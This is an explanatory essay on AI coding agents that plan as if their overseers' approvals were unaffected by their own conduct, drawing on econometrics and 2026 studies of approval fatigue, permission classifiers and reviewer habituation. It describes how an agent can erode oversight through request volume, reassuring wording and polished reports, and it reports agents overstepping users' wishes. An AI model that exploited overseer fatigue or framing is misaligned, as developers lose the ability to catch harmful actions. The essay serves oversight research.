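# AI agents that treat their overseers' decisions as outside their influence: how the assumption fails and what follows

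## What it means to treat oversight as exogenous

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and chooses each step in light of the last. Some steps can do irreversible damage, so companies and regulators want people to keep watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor an automated system, validate its work, intervene or override it. An agent can treat this oversight as exogenous, meaning that it plans as if approvals, rejections, corrections and shutdowns were outside its influence, even though its own conduct helps produce them. Few researchers have studied this assumption directly in AI agents. Most of the relevant theory comes from economics and machine learning,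 and each step in applying it to overseers has to be justified.

Consider a coding agent that must get a developer's permission before it runs a command. Suppose it plans as if the developer will read the two-hundredth request as carefully as the first. Under that assumption, asking has almost no downside and can only make things safer, so the agent asks about everything, including listing a directory, running the tests and installing a package. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so the developer approves them, and by mid-afternoon is approving them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the AI company ran for its coding agent, in which testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent still relies on the developer to catch a bad command, but its own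 requests have made the developer less careful, which can happen even if the agent has no aim of tiring anyone.

### The missing arrow

The overseer is the person, team or automated system that approves, rejects, corrects or stops what an agent does. In Claude Code's auto mode, the overseer is mostly software, with a classifier that checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The difference between a policy and a single action matters in the coding example, where a policy of asking about everything tires people even though no single request does.

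A variable is exogenous if something outside the system under study determines its value, and endogenous if other variables inside the system do. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) uses taxes as an example. Governments set tax rates in reaction to economic indicators and political pressure, so taxation is endogenous in the historical data. But when an economist asks what would happen if the government simply raised the rate, taxation is treated as exogenous. Whether a variable is exogenous therefore depends on the model. For example, a developer's care is exogenous in a model of one permission request but endogenous in a model of a whole working day.

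An agent treats oversight as exogenous when it assumes that its own conduct does not affect the overseer's decisions. Those decisions can still vary for other reasons, as when a developer reviews more carefully in the morning than at night. The agent may also react strongly to oversight, for example by attempting less where rejections are common. The assumption leaves out the overseer's reaction to the agent. This reaction is described by the response function, the rule for how the overseer's decisions change as the agent's policy changes. Part of the function can sometimes be read off the software. In auto mode, three blocks in a row or twenty in a session return Claude Code to manual approval, so a policy that is blocked often ends up with a different overseer. When the overseer is a person, nobody writes the function down. A naive agent plans as if the overseer's present behaviour were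 fixed, while an informed agent plans with a correct model of the response function.

A causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, shows what the naive agent omits. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with two layers. The lower layer represents what happens in a single episode, and the upper layer represents the rules, or mechanisms, behind those events. For an overseen agent, the lower layer needs three nodes: the agent's action, the overseer's decision and the agent's payoff. An arrow runs from the action to the decision, because the overseer sees the request before ruling on it, and the action and the decision each have an arrow to the payoff. In the upper layer, the agent's policy has an arrow down to its action, and the overseer's decision rule has an arrow down to the decision.

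A naive agent's causal model can include an arrow from the overseer's decision rule to the agent's policy, since the agent adapts its behavior to the oversight it expects. The model leaves out the arrow from the agent's policy to the overseer's rule, through which the policy influences every decision the overseer makes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) routinely draws such arrows between players, because a player typically chooses a rule while considering the other players' rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls the graph with all of these arrows removed the independent mechanised graph. Both papers are about players who deliberate, but the arrow also exists for a tired developer who doesn't, because a change in the agent's policy still changes the developer's rule.

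The two layers also give a way to test whether the arrow exists. If an experimenter changes one action in one episode, the overseer's rule stays the same, so the result shows only how that rule treats the action. To detect a response, the experimenter has to change the agent's policy across many episodes, give the overseer time to adapt, and then check whether the rule has changed. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish interventions made before the parties settle on their policies, when they can still adapt, from interventions made afterward. A naive agent predicts what a new policy would earn from how the overseer would currently treat each action. That calculation is right for a single episode but can fail for a lasting change, because the overseer may adapt.

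### Two routes of influence

An overseer whose decisions didn't depend on anything the agent did would be useless. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out a signal from noise, makes this precise with two quantities, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models acting as overseers. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work, and it grows with the gap between the rates at which the overseer rejects each. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. A reviewer who rejects 30% of flawed work and 30% of sound work has a sensitivity of zero, so rejecting 30% of work at random would do as well.

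The overseer's decisions ought to depend on what the agent actually did. If an agent starts deleting files outside its project, the overseer should reject more of its actions. An agent that foresees this and stays inside the project is responding to oversight as its designers would hope.

The other way an agent can influence a decision is by changing the state of the person who makes it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions, preferences and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. The AI system's behaviour can change this state, so the same person may evaluate the same action differently at different times. A large volume of requests can tire an overseer, and a long run of harmless prompts can make approval a habit. Wording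 can make a risky step look routine, and a fluent report can win more trust than the work deserves. Each of these changes the decision without changing the work under review. Some things that make an overseer less likely to notice a warning sign are outside the agent's influence, such as badly designed interfaces and gaps in training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists both as obstacles, along with lapses of attention and motivation.

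This kind of influence need not favour the agent. *Beyond Accuracy* describes two ways a detailed record of an agent's steps could affect an overseer. The record might look rigorous and make errors harder to catch, which lowers the overseer's sensitivity. It might also contain more claims than the overseer can confirm, which moves the overseer's criterion toward rejection and leads them to reject sound work along with the flawed.

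Even an alert overseer's decisions can fail to reflect what the agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python script called setup.py. The request looks ordinary, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and a developer who sees only the command decides without seeing that code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), research on permission prompts has found that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it.

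The boundary between the two routes is sometimes unclear. An overseer who checks less after a month of good work has learned something from the agent's conduct, and the resulting trust may be reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, and notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, encounter the same difficulty with a content recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users or driving some away until those who remain are easy to predict. The second method is steering, which means scoring better by changing the conditions or people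 one is judged by instead of fitting them as they are. Krueger and colleagues do not regard every such shift as bad. A working collision alarm makes its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid collisions, which is what drivers want. A rough test for oversight is whether a rested and well-informed overseer would have made the same decision about the same conduct. This test will not settle every case, since people disagree about what a well-informed overseer would want.

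### Where the assumption comes from

The assumption that oversight is exogenous often comes from the data. The agent may have followed a single policy for the whole period the records cover. The records then show how often the overseer approved each type of request under that policy, but they are a poor guide to what the overseer would do under another. A model trained on them can easily treat the approval rates as if they depended only on the overseer. Long sessions may hint at the agent's influence, if approvals come faster as requests pile up, but an analyst has to look for this pattern.

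Carroll and colleagues find a related problem in standard methods for aligning AI systems with human preferences. Developers first learn a model of what a person would reward, then hold it fixed while they train an agent to score well against it. On one reading, the method evaluates everything that happens later by what the person would have rewarded at the start, even after the agent has changed the person. Robert Lucas raised the general problem in economics in 1976. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he objected that forecasting models built on data from one government policy assume that people's decision rules will stay the same under another, although economic theory gives strong reason to expect them to change.

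Balke and Pearl warn of a separate fault in such records, which would remain even if nobody's rule ever changed. In oversight, this fault arises if the overseer looks hardest at sessions that already seem risky. The records will then show close scrutiny alongside bad outcomes, and a careless reader may conclude that the scrutiny causes them.

The learning algorithm may also have no way to represent the influence of an agent's policy on its overseer. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action fix the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent's policy affects these only through the action it selects. An overseer in such a world can refuse some actions, but its rule for refusing them can't change with the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement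 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as an assumption of classical reinforcement learning and points to cases that break it, such as human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and so respond to its policy before any particular manoeuvre. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the agents of the standard theory as "decoupled" from their world, and argues that the theory's assumption of a stationary environment fails once other parties in it are also learning.

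The standard model can partly account for fatigue if the state includes the number of prompts the developer has already seen. Fatigue is then an effect of the agent's past actions, and a learner that looks far enough ahead can discover it. The problem remains for any influence the state omits, and for overseers who act on what they expect the agent to do. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the model to supervisors who replace an agent's actions, and lets the action that takes effect depend on the agent's whole policy. The paper proves that some familiar learning methods still learn the policy that would be best if no supervisor existed.

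A designer can also remove the arrow on purpose. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents on an objective that gives no credit for gains that come through changes to a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. This removes the arrow from the objective but not from the world, so the agent may still change the person as a side effect.

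### A small model

A model with one choice and one response is enough to make the assumption precise. The agent chooses its boldness a, a number of at least 0, which stands for the amount of riskier work it attempts as a standing policy. Its payoff is

payoff = 2a − a²/2 − s·a.

The term 2a is the gain from riskier work. The term a²/2 is a cost that grows faster than the work itself, as it would if the agent took on the easiest risky jobs first. In the last term, s is scrutiny: the expected cost to the agent of checks and rejections, per unit of boldness. The overseer's response function is

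s = 1 + k·a, and never below 0.

The number k measures how strongly the agent's boldness affects the overseer's watchfulness, which is the arrow missing from the naive agent's picture. If k is positive, the overseer grows more watchful as the agent grows bolder, and if k is negative, the overseer grows more complacent. If k is zero, the naive agent's picture is correct.

A naive agent observes some level of scrutiny and treats s as a constant. One more unit of boldness then changes its payoff at the rate 2 − a − s. The rate falls steadily as a rises, so the payoff peaks where the rate reaches zero, at

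a = 2 − s.

When s is greater than 2, the rate is negative from the start, so the agent chooses a = 0. The calculation does not involve k.

The model is an illustration and is not based on measurements of real overseers. It also combines both routes of influence into one number, k. A positive k could describe an overseer who checks risky work harder because it is risky, or one who has become irritable after too many long reports. Scrutiny, s, lowers the agent's payoff but does not measure how well the overseer detects bad work, since an overseer who rejects sound work also raises s. The payoff is the agent's alone and leaves out any harm to the developer or third parties, so the level of boldness that maximizes it may be far more than anyone else would want.

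## How overseers respond to the agents they oversee

The naive agent's assumption holds only if k is zero. Most of the evidence on k for AI agents comes from 2026 studies of software developers, and it leaves little doubt that overseers' decisions depend on what they receive from the agent. The direction of the effect is less clear, since the same developer may approve the hundredth routine command with little scrutiny and then stop at a request to delete a folder.

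### One dangerous command

The figures of 17% and 5% come from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

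The classifier's rate stayed flat however long a session ran, which makes fatigue a plausible explanation for the testers' decline, but the decline could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it placed that command at random, or why some sessions ran longer than others. If careless testers click through prompts faster and so reach the fiftieth more often, the late group would contain more careless people, and the rate would fall even if nobody's attention slipped during the session. Random placement would not fully solve this, because the command can appear late only in a session that lasts long enough. A better design would fix the length of every session and randomise how many harmless prompts come before the dangerous one.

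The setting also affects how well the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary work. Testers had no project to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether long sessions made them worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones (lower sensitivity) or less willing to reject anything (a shifted criterion). Still, a selection effect would have to be strong to explain a fall of more than two-thirds on its own.

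Even an automated overseer that does not tire, such as this classifier with its flat rate, can be influenced by what the agent does and what happened earlier in the session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's engineers tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something earlier in the session as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action.

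### Approving by habit and by rule

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but a developer who studied every request might approve nearly as many, since most of them are harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Users of the same product thus respond very differently depending on what they are asked to review. They can give an opinion on the work when they review a plan, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work to get their approval for a command. The gap still doesn't measure attention, because plans may be wrong more often, or may be sound but not what the user had in mind.

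Many users have also stopped deciding case by case. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice has the same effect because a script can run almost anything. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

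A developer who approves commands carelessly when tired at five in the afternoon may be careful again the next morning, but a standing rule that allows all Python scripts stays in the settings file. If the agent keeps planning as if a person reads each command, it will be wrong about those scripts however attentive the developer is. Because the rule is written down, though, the agent or its designers could look up this part of the response function.

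### What changes with experience

Oversight also changes over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (unbroken stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. The increase in automatic approval therefore may not mean that users grew complacent.

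The two trends make sense together if users interrupt as a substitute for approving. Users who approve each action seldom need to interrupt, because they have already had a chance to stop it. Without that check, they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Complacent users would neither approve each action nor interrupt, so the figures point to a change in how users oversee the agent, though they do not show that the new method catches as many errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Automatic approval may also lengthen turns, giving users more time to interrupt even if they watch no more closely than before.

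A change in who is using the product could produce the same curves without anyone changing their habits. Suppose cautious users choose automatic approval in 10% of sessions and relaxed users in 50%. If three-quarters of newcomers are cautious, newcomers average 20%. If cautious users tend to leave, so that they make up only a quarter of those who reach 750 sessions, that group averages 40%. Selection on this scale is plausible because the approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared, on February 18, 2026, had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that the default settings push new users toward manual approval, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

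Overseers can also reasonably intervene less when an agent's work improves. Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

Following the same people over time removes some of the selection problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. Approval rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of reviewers' histories to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of those histories to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply growing more lenient. Yu and colleagues favour habituation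 as the explanation, since the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

However, better code would produce much the same pattern. All the main agents in the data received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found no significant decline in how technically specific the comments in the same dataset were or how far they suggested a constructive fix. This fits improving code slightly better than it fits reviewers who had stopped reading, but it does not rule out either.

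### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such decline is inherent in overseeing, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They connect several effects that automation researchers have long studied. The most immediate is approval fatigue, in which people who answer prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. As people move from doing a task to watching a machine do it, they also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on and what it implies, and over longer periods they lose the skill to do the task themselves.

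The last of these is the core of what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare failure that needs human intervention. With a coding agent, a developer who has delegated most programming for a year would then have to spot a subtle flaw in an unfamiliar part of the program.

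These effects work at different speeds, so it may be hard to describe them with a single response function. A break can relieve fatigue but will not restore a lost skill. An overseer who has lost the skill may try to be careful and still miss the flaw. In signal detection terms, such an overseer could reject more work without getting better at telling flawed work from sound work.

The paper argues from existing research, and its evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Decades of automation research support its claims about complacency and loss of awareness. The evidence for lasting damage from language models is newer and less direct. It includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a model, which is a different task from reviewing commands as a programmer.

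Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The autonomy figures partly support the objection, because experienced users do appear to have found a less tiring way to supervise. However, usage logs cannot show whether supervising this way preserves the skills needed to step in.

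Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that using an explanation takes the attention and judgement that have declined, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on the approvals of tired people may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

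### Experiments on what triggers scrutiny

Usage data cannot easily separate the agent's influence from everything else that changes over time, but an experimenter who controls the agent's output can do this better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks on others, and on the rest passed the checks despite containing a silent defect. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

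The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but weak evidence of how much. The difference held after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. The obvious explanation is that a visible failure made people look harder and a single success relaxed them again. However, participants who encountered the silent defect before any visible failure in the round caught about 39% of these defects, which is hard to explain if scrutiny depends only on recent failures.

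Feedback may have a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice could account for part of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed, and in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agent that asked its overseer whether they had reviewed the work carefully would therefore learn little from a confident yes.

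People may also look more closely when an agent attempts dangerous actions more often. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% when a session contained a single dangerous command. Frequent threats give an overseer practice and a reason to look. But the players knew they were looking for threats, and the commands were different, so frequency cannot explain the whole difference. Some players also caught many threats by blocking almost everything. While 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

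Sending overseers fewer prompts may not be enough to make them more careful. Yan (2026) tested something close to this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. Another wrote standing rules beforehand and saw only 10.9 prompts on average. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every request.

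Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected, though Yan did not test that explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone, and the requests that group saw depended on the rules its members had chosen. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show much about fatigue that sets in after 50 prompts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an overseer's care depends only on the number of earlier prompts.

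The information in an approval prompt can greatly affect how well people judge an agent's requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people one of four approval screens and asked each to judge six safe and six unsafe requests. People who saw a conventional prompt, which only briefly described the action, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those whose screen also showed the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined consequence approved 24.2%. With the fuller screen, people rejected unsafe requests at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than safe ones, compared with about 37 points with the conventional prompt, so they were better at telling the two apart as well as readier to refuse.

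Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, reorganising the same facts around the consequence, had an uncertain effect. Hossain and colleagues varied the screen, not the agent, but an agent that writes the description of its own request could influence the decision in either direction by the same means.

### The sign of k

None of these studies varied the agent's boldness as a standing policy and waited for overseers to adapt. Applying any of the findings to k therefore requires a further assumption, and none of them gives a value for k.

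The evidence for negative k comes mainly from the effects of volume and familiarity on overseers. The catch rate was lower late in Anthropic's test sessions, which suggests that an overseer will grow less watchful if a bolder agent sends more requests. More requests also encourage people to write standing rules. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose over time, which also supports negative k if the rise came from habituation and a bolder agent's work mostly seems to go well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate.

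The same survey contains the most direct evidence for positive k. In it, 76.6% of respondents said they check a request more closely when it would write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Such requests are close to what boldness means in the small model, although people's accounts of their own care may not match what they do. The response to visible failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also suggests positive k, if a bolder agent has more visible failures. The gap between the browser game and Anthropic's test sessions is also consistent with positive k, but it is weak evidence because the two differ in so many ways.

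Several results show or suggest that oversight is endogenous, but they don't establish the sign of k. The comparison of approved commands with rejected plans is between two kinds of request, not two levels of boldness. The change of method in the autonomy study could also be due to selection. Hossain and colleagues changed the screen and Yan changed the permission system, rather than the agent's boldness.

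The same overseer can respond in both ways. When an agent's risks keep succeeding, its developer has less reason to look closely, so scrutiny falls as boldness rises. When one of those risks visibly goes wrong, the developer starts checking again, perhaps only until the next few tasks succeed. The appearance of the work also affects scrutiny. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collected comments from practitioners who said that polished AI code lowers a reviewer's guard, but it also found reviewers who treat AI code with particular suspicion. A constant k is therefore a simplification, since k may be negative for an agent whose mistakes stay hidden and positive for an equally bold agent whose mistakes are visible.

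## Reduced-form models, structural models and the Lucas critique

An agent can use two kinds of model to predict how its overseer will treat a new policy. A reduced-form model records how observed quantities move together, but not the decisions that produce the pattern. For a code reviewer, it could be a table of past approval rates, such as 99% for running tests and 60% for deleting a folder. A structural model describes the decisions and causes behind the pattern, and is meant to hold even when a policy changes. For the same reviewer, it would include their available attention, their beliefs about the agent and their goals.

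An invented example shows how the two can give different results. Suppose reading a request properly takes one minute and always reveals whether it is harmful, while the damage from a harmful request that gets through takes 100 minutes to repair. A reviewer who wants to lose as little time as possible will read every request if they believe more than 1 in 100 are harmful. The current agent's rate is 2 in 100, so the reviewer reads everything, and the table shows an approval rate of zero for harmful requests.

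The developers then release a more careful version of the agent, which makes 1 harmful request in 200. Based on the table, they expect the reviewer to catch every harmful request. But once the reviewer learns the new rate, the reviewer stops reading requests, because reading one takes a minute and saves only half a minute of repairs on average. In a thousand requests, the old agent made 20 harmful ones and caused no damage, while all 5 that the new agent makes get through.

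The table accurately recorded how the reviewer treated the old agent, but its entries depended on the reviewer's beliefs about that agent, which the table does not include. The structural model gives the right answer because the two costs it holds fixed do not depend on the agent's policy. Building the table requires only a log, while building the structural model requires measuring the costs and defending the assumption that reviewers weigh them in this way, which a tired reviewer may not do.

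### When past frequencies predict the effect of a decision

As Balke and Pearl describe the usual reduced-form method, an analyst predicts the outcome Y of setting a decision variable X to the value x by computing E(Y | X = x), the average of Y over past cases in which X equaled x. This works only if the past values of X were independent of every unrecorded factor that affects Y. Balke and Pearl complain that economists take this independence for granted whenever a government controls X, although being able to set X from now on does not show what determined its values in the past.

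An agent's control over its own requests creates the same temptation. Suppose a coding agent can attach test reports to the changes it proposes. Half of its changes are easy and half are hard. The reviewer ignores the reports and approves 95% of the easy changes and 45% of the hard ones. Because tests tend to pass on easy work, the agent has attached reports to 80% of the easy changes and 20% of the hard ones. The log doesn't record difficulty, so it shows 85% approval for changes with a report and 55% for changes without one. If the agent acted on this evidence and attached a report to every change, it would expect 85% approval and get 70%.

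To fix this, Balke and Pearl take a structural model, delete the equation that determined X in the past, set X to x and leave the other equations unchanged. In the example, this means discarding the agent's old habit of reporting mostly on easy work, then averaging the reviewer's approval rates for easy and hard changes, weighted by how often each kind occurs, which gives 70%.

This fault, which statisticians call confounding, differs from the one Lucas raised because the reviewer's behaviour never changed. Balke and Pearl point out that it can arise even in a physical system without people. The agent could remove the confounding by attaching reports at random, which would show that they make no difference. But randomising single requests would not fix the fault Lucas raised, because it cannot show how a reviewer's rule would respond to a new policy. If a reviewer does read test reports,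 a small trial might correctly find that a report raises approval by ten points, yet the effect could vanish once every change comes with one.

### Three grades of exogeneity

Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983), in *Exogeneity*, argued that economists used one word for several conditions, and that the condition an analyst needs depends on the purpose of the model. Their definitions can be applied to the agent's requests, z, and the overseer's decisions on them, y. The joint probability of the two splits into

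p(y, z) = p(y | z; r) · p(z; a),

where r stands for the parameters of the overseer's rule and a for those of the agent's policy. (Both factors may also depend on the history so far.) The definitions set out when an analyst can study the first factor and neglect the second.

The requests are weakly exogenous if r alone determines what the analyst wants to know and neither r nor a restricts the values the other can take. The analyst can then estimate how the reviewer treats requests without modelling how the agent chooses them. This would hold for an agent that works through a queue of tasks in an order set by someone who knows nothing about the reviewer. It would fail for an agent that saves its risky requests for moments when the reviewer seems hurried, if the log doesn't record hurry. The analyst then couldn't separate the reviewer's attitude to risk from the effect of being rushed.

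Strong exogeneity also requires that past decisions don't help predict future requests once the analyst knows the past requests. This matters when forecasting several steps ahead. If the agent follows its queue whatever the reviewer decides, the analyst can forecast a week of requests first and then the decisions on them. If the agent drops a line of work after a rejection, Tuesday's requests depend on Monday's decisions, so the analyst has to forecast requests and decisions together.

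Super exogeneity is weak exogeneity plus the condition that r stays the same when a changes. A filter that blocks every command on a fixed list nearly meets this condition, since whether it blocks a command doesn't depend on how often the agent sends it. A developer who reads less carefully after 50 prompts violates the condition, because an agent that sends more prompts faces a different rule.

Planning a new policy means changing a, so only super exogeneity justifies reusing an old estimate of r. The reviewer in the opening example could satisfy the other two conditions. The log gave a correct estimate of how that reviewer treated the old agent's requests, and it could have supported good forecasts for as long as the old agent stayed in use. Planning doesn't require strong exogeneity, since an agent that reacts to every rejection can still rely on a rule that doesn't change. The naive agent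 assumes the extra condition in super exogeneity, that the overseer's rule does not change when the agent's policy does, and only records that span a change of policy can test this assumption.

### Why the estimates move with the policy

Lucas directed his critique at the large forecasting models that economists were using to compare government policies. These models have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

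Here y(t) describes the state of the economy in period t, x(t) contains the variables set from outside, including policy instruments such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. The economist chooses the form of the function F and uses past data to estimate θ, a list of fixed numbers such as the share of any extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist puts a planned series of x values into the equation, leaves θ unchanged and computes the resulting path of y.

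The objection is that a change in policy also changes θ. θ summarises people's decision rules, such as how much households consume at each level of income and how much firms invest at each tax rate, and people look ahead when they choose these rules. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine cares about next year's taxes as well as this year's, so its rule depends on how it expects the government to set them. If the government starts setting taxes in a new way, the firm's expectations will eventually change, and so will its best rule. An economist who holds θ fixed is therefore working out how the new policy would affect people who still expect the old one.

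Lucas instead treats θ as a function of λ, the parameters of the policy rule. The economy follows the same equation with θ(λ) in place of θ, so the economist has to estimate how people's decision rules vary with the policy rule. For an overseen agent, θ(λ) is the overseer's response function. In the small model, boldness a replaces λ, scrutiny s replaces θ, and the function is s = 1 + k·a.

The resulting errors can be large. Lucas examined estimates of how an investment tax credit affects firms' demand for equipment. These estimates assumed that firms expect any change in the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a much stronger reason to buy now than one that expects it to last. Lucas calculated that if the credit were typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would raise firms' desired capital by about 4.5 times as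 much as the standard method predicts. By analogy, an overseer might respond differently to a burst of risky work in the week before a release than to the same work if they expected it to continue indefinitely.

The forecasting models predict well in the short run, which would be good evidence for their long policy simulations if θ were fixed, because the same equation produces both. But Lucas noticed that forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted the intercepts to offset recent errors. These practices make sense if θ drifts. Lucas borrowed a model of drift from Cooley and Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period. In that model, a forecaster who keeps updating can predict the next quarter well, but uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. Similarly, a company could refit its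 table of approval rates every night and predict the next day's approvals almost perfectly, yet have no idea what the reviewer would do with a different agent.

### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models in Lucas's time implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how the pattern could appear in the data even if no such trade-off existed.

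In his model, sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price is higher than they expected, either demand for their product has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices have risen, which is not. Since they cannot tell which, they attribute part of the surprise to each and produce somewhat more. Over all markets together,

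output = normal output + w·b·(inflation − expected inflation),

where b measures how strongly sellers respond to a price they believe is relatively high, and w is the fraction of a surprise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose that w·b is 0.5, inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year with no inflation it is 1% below. An economist with decades of such data will find a stable slope of one half. If the government then tries to raise output by running 4% inflation every year, sellers come to expect 4%, the term in brackets averages zero, and output returns to normal with inflation twice as high as before.

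The slope can also change. Lucas derives w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If more erratic policy raises σ² from τ² to 3τ², w falls from one half to one quarter. Sellers respond less to a surprising price because they have learned that it is more likely to reflect general inflation.

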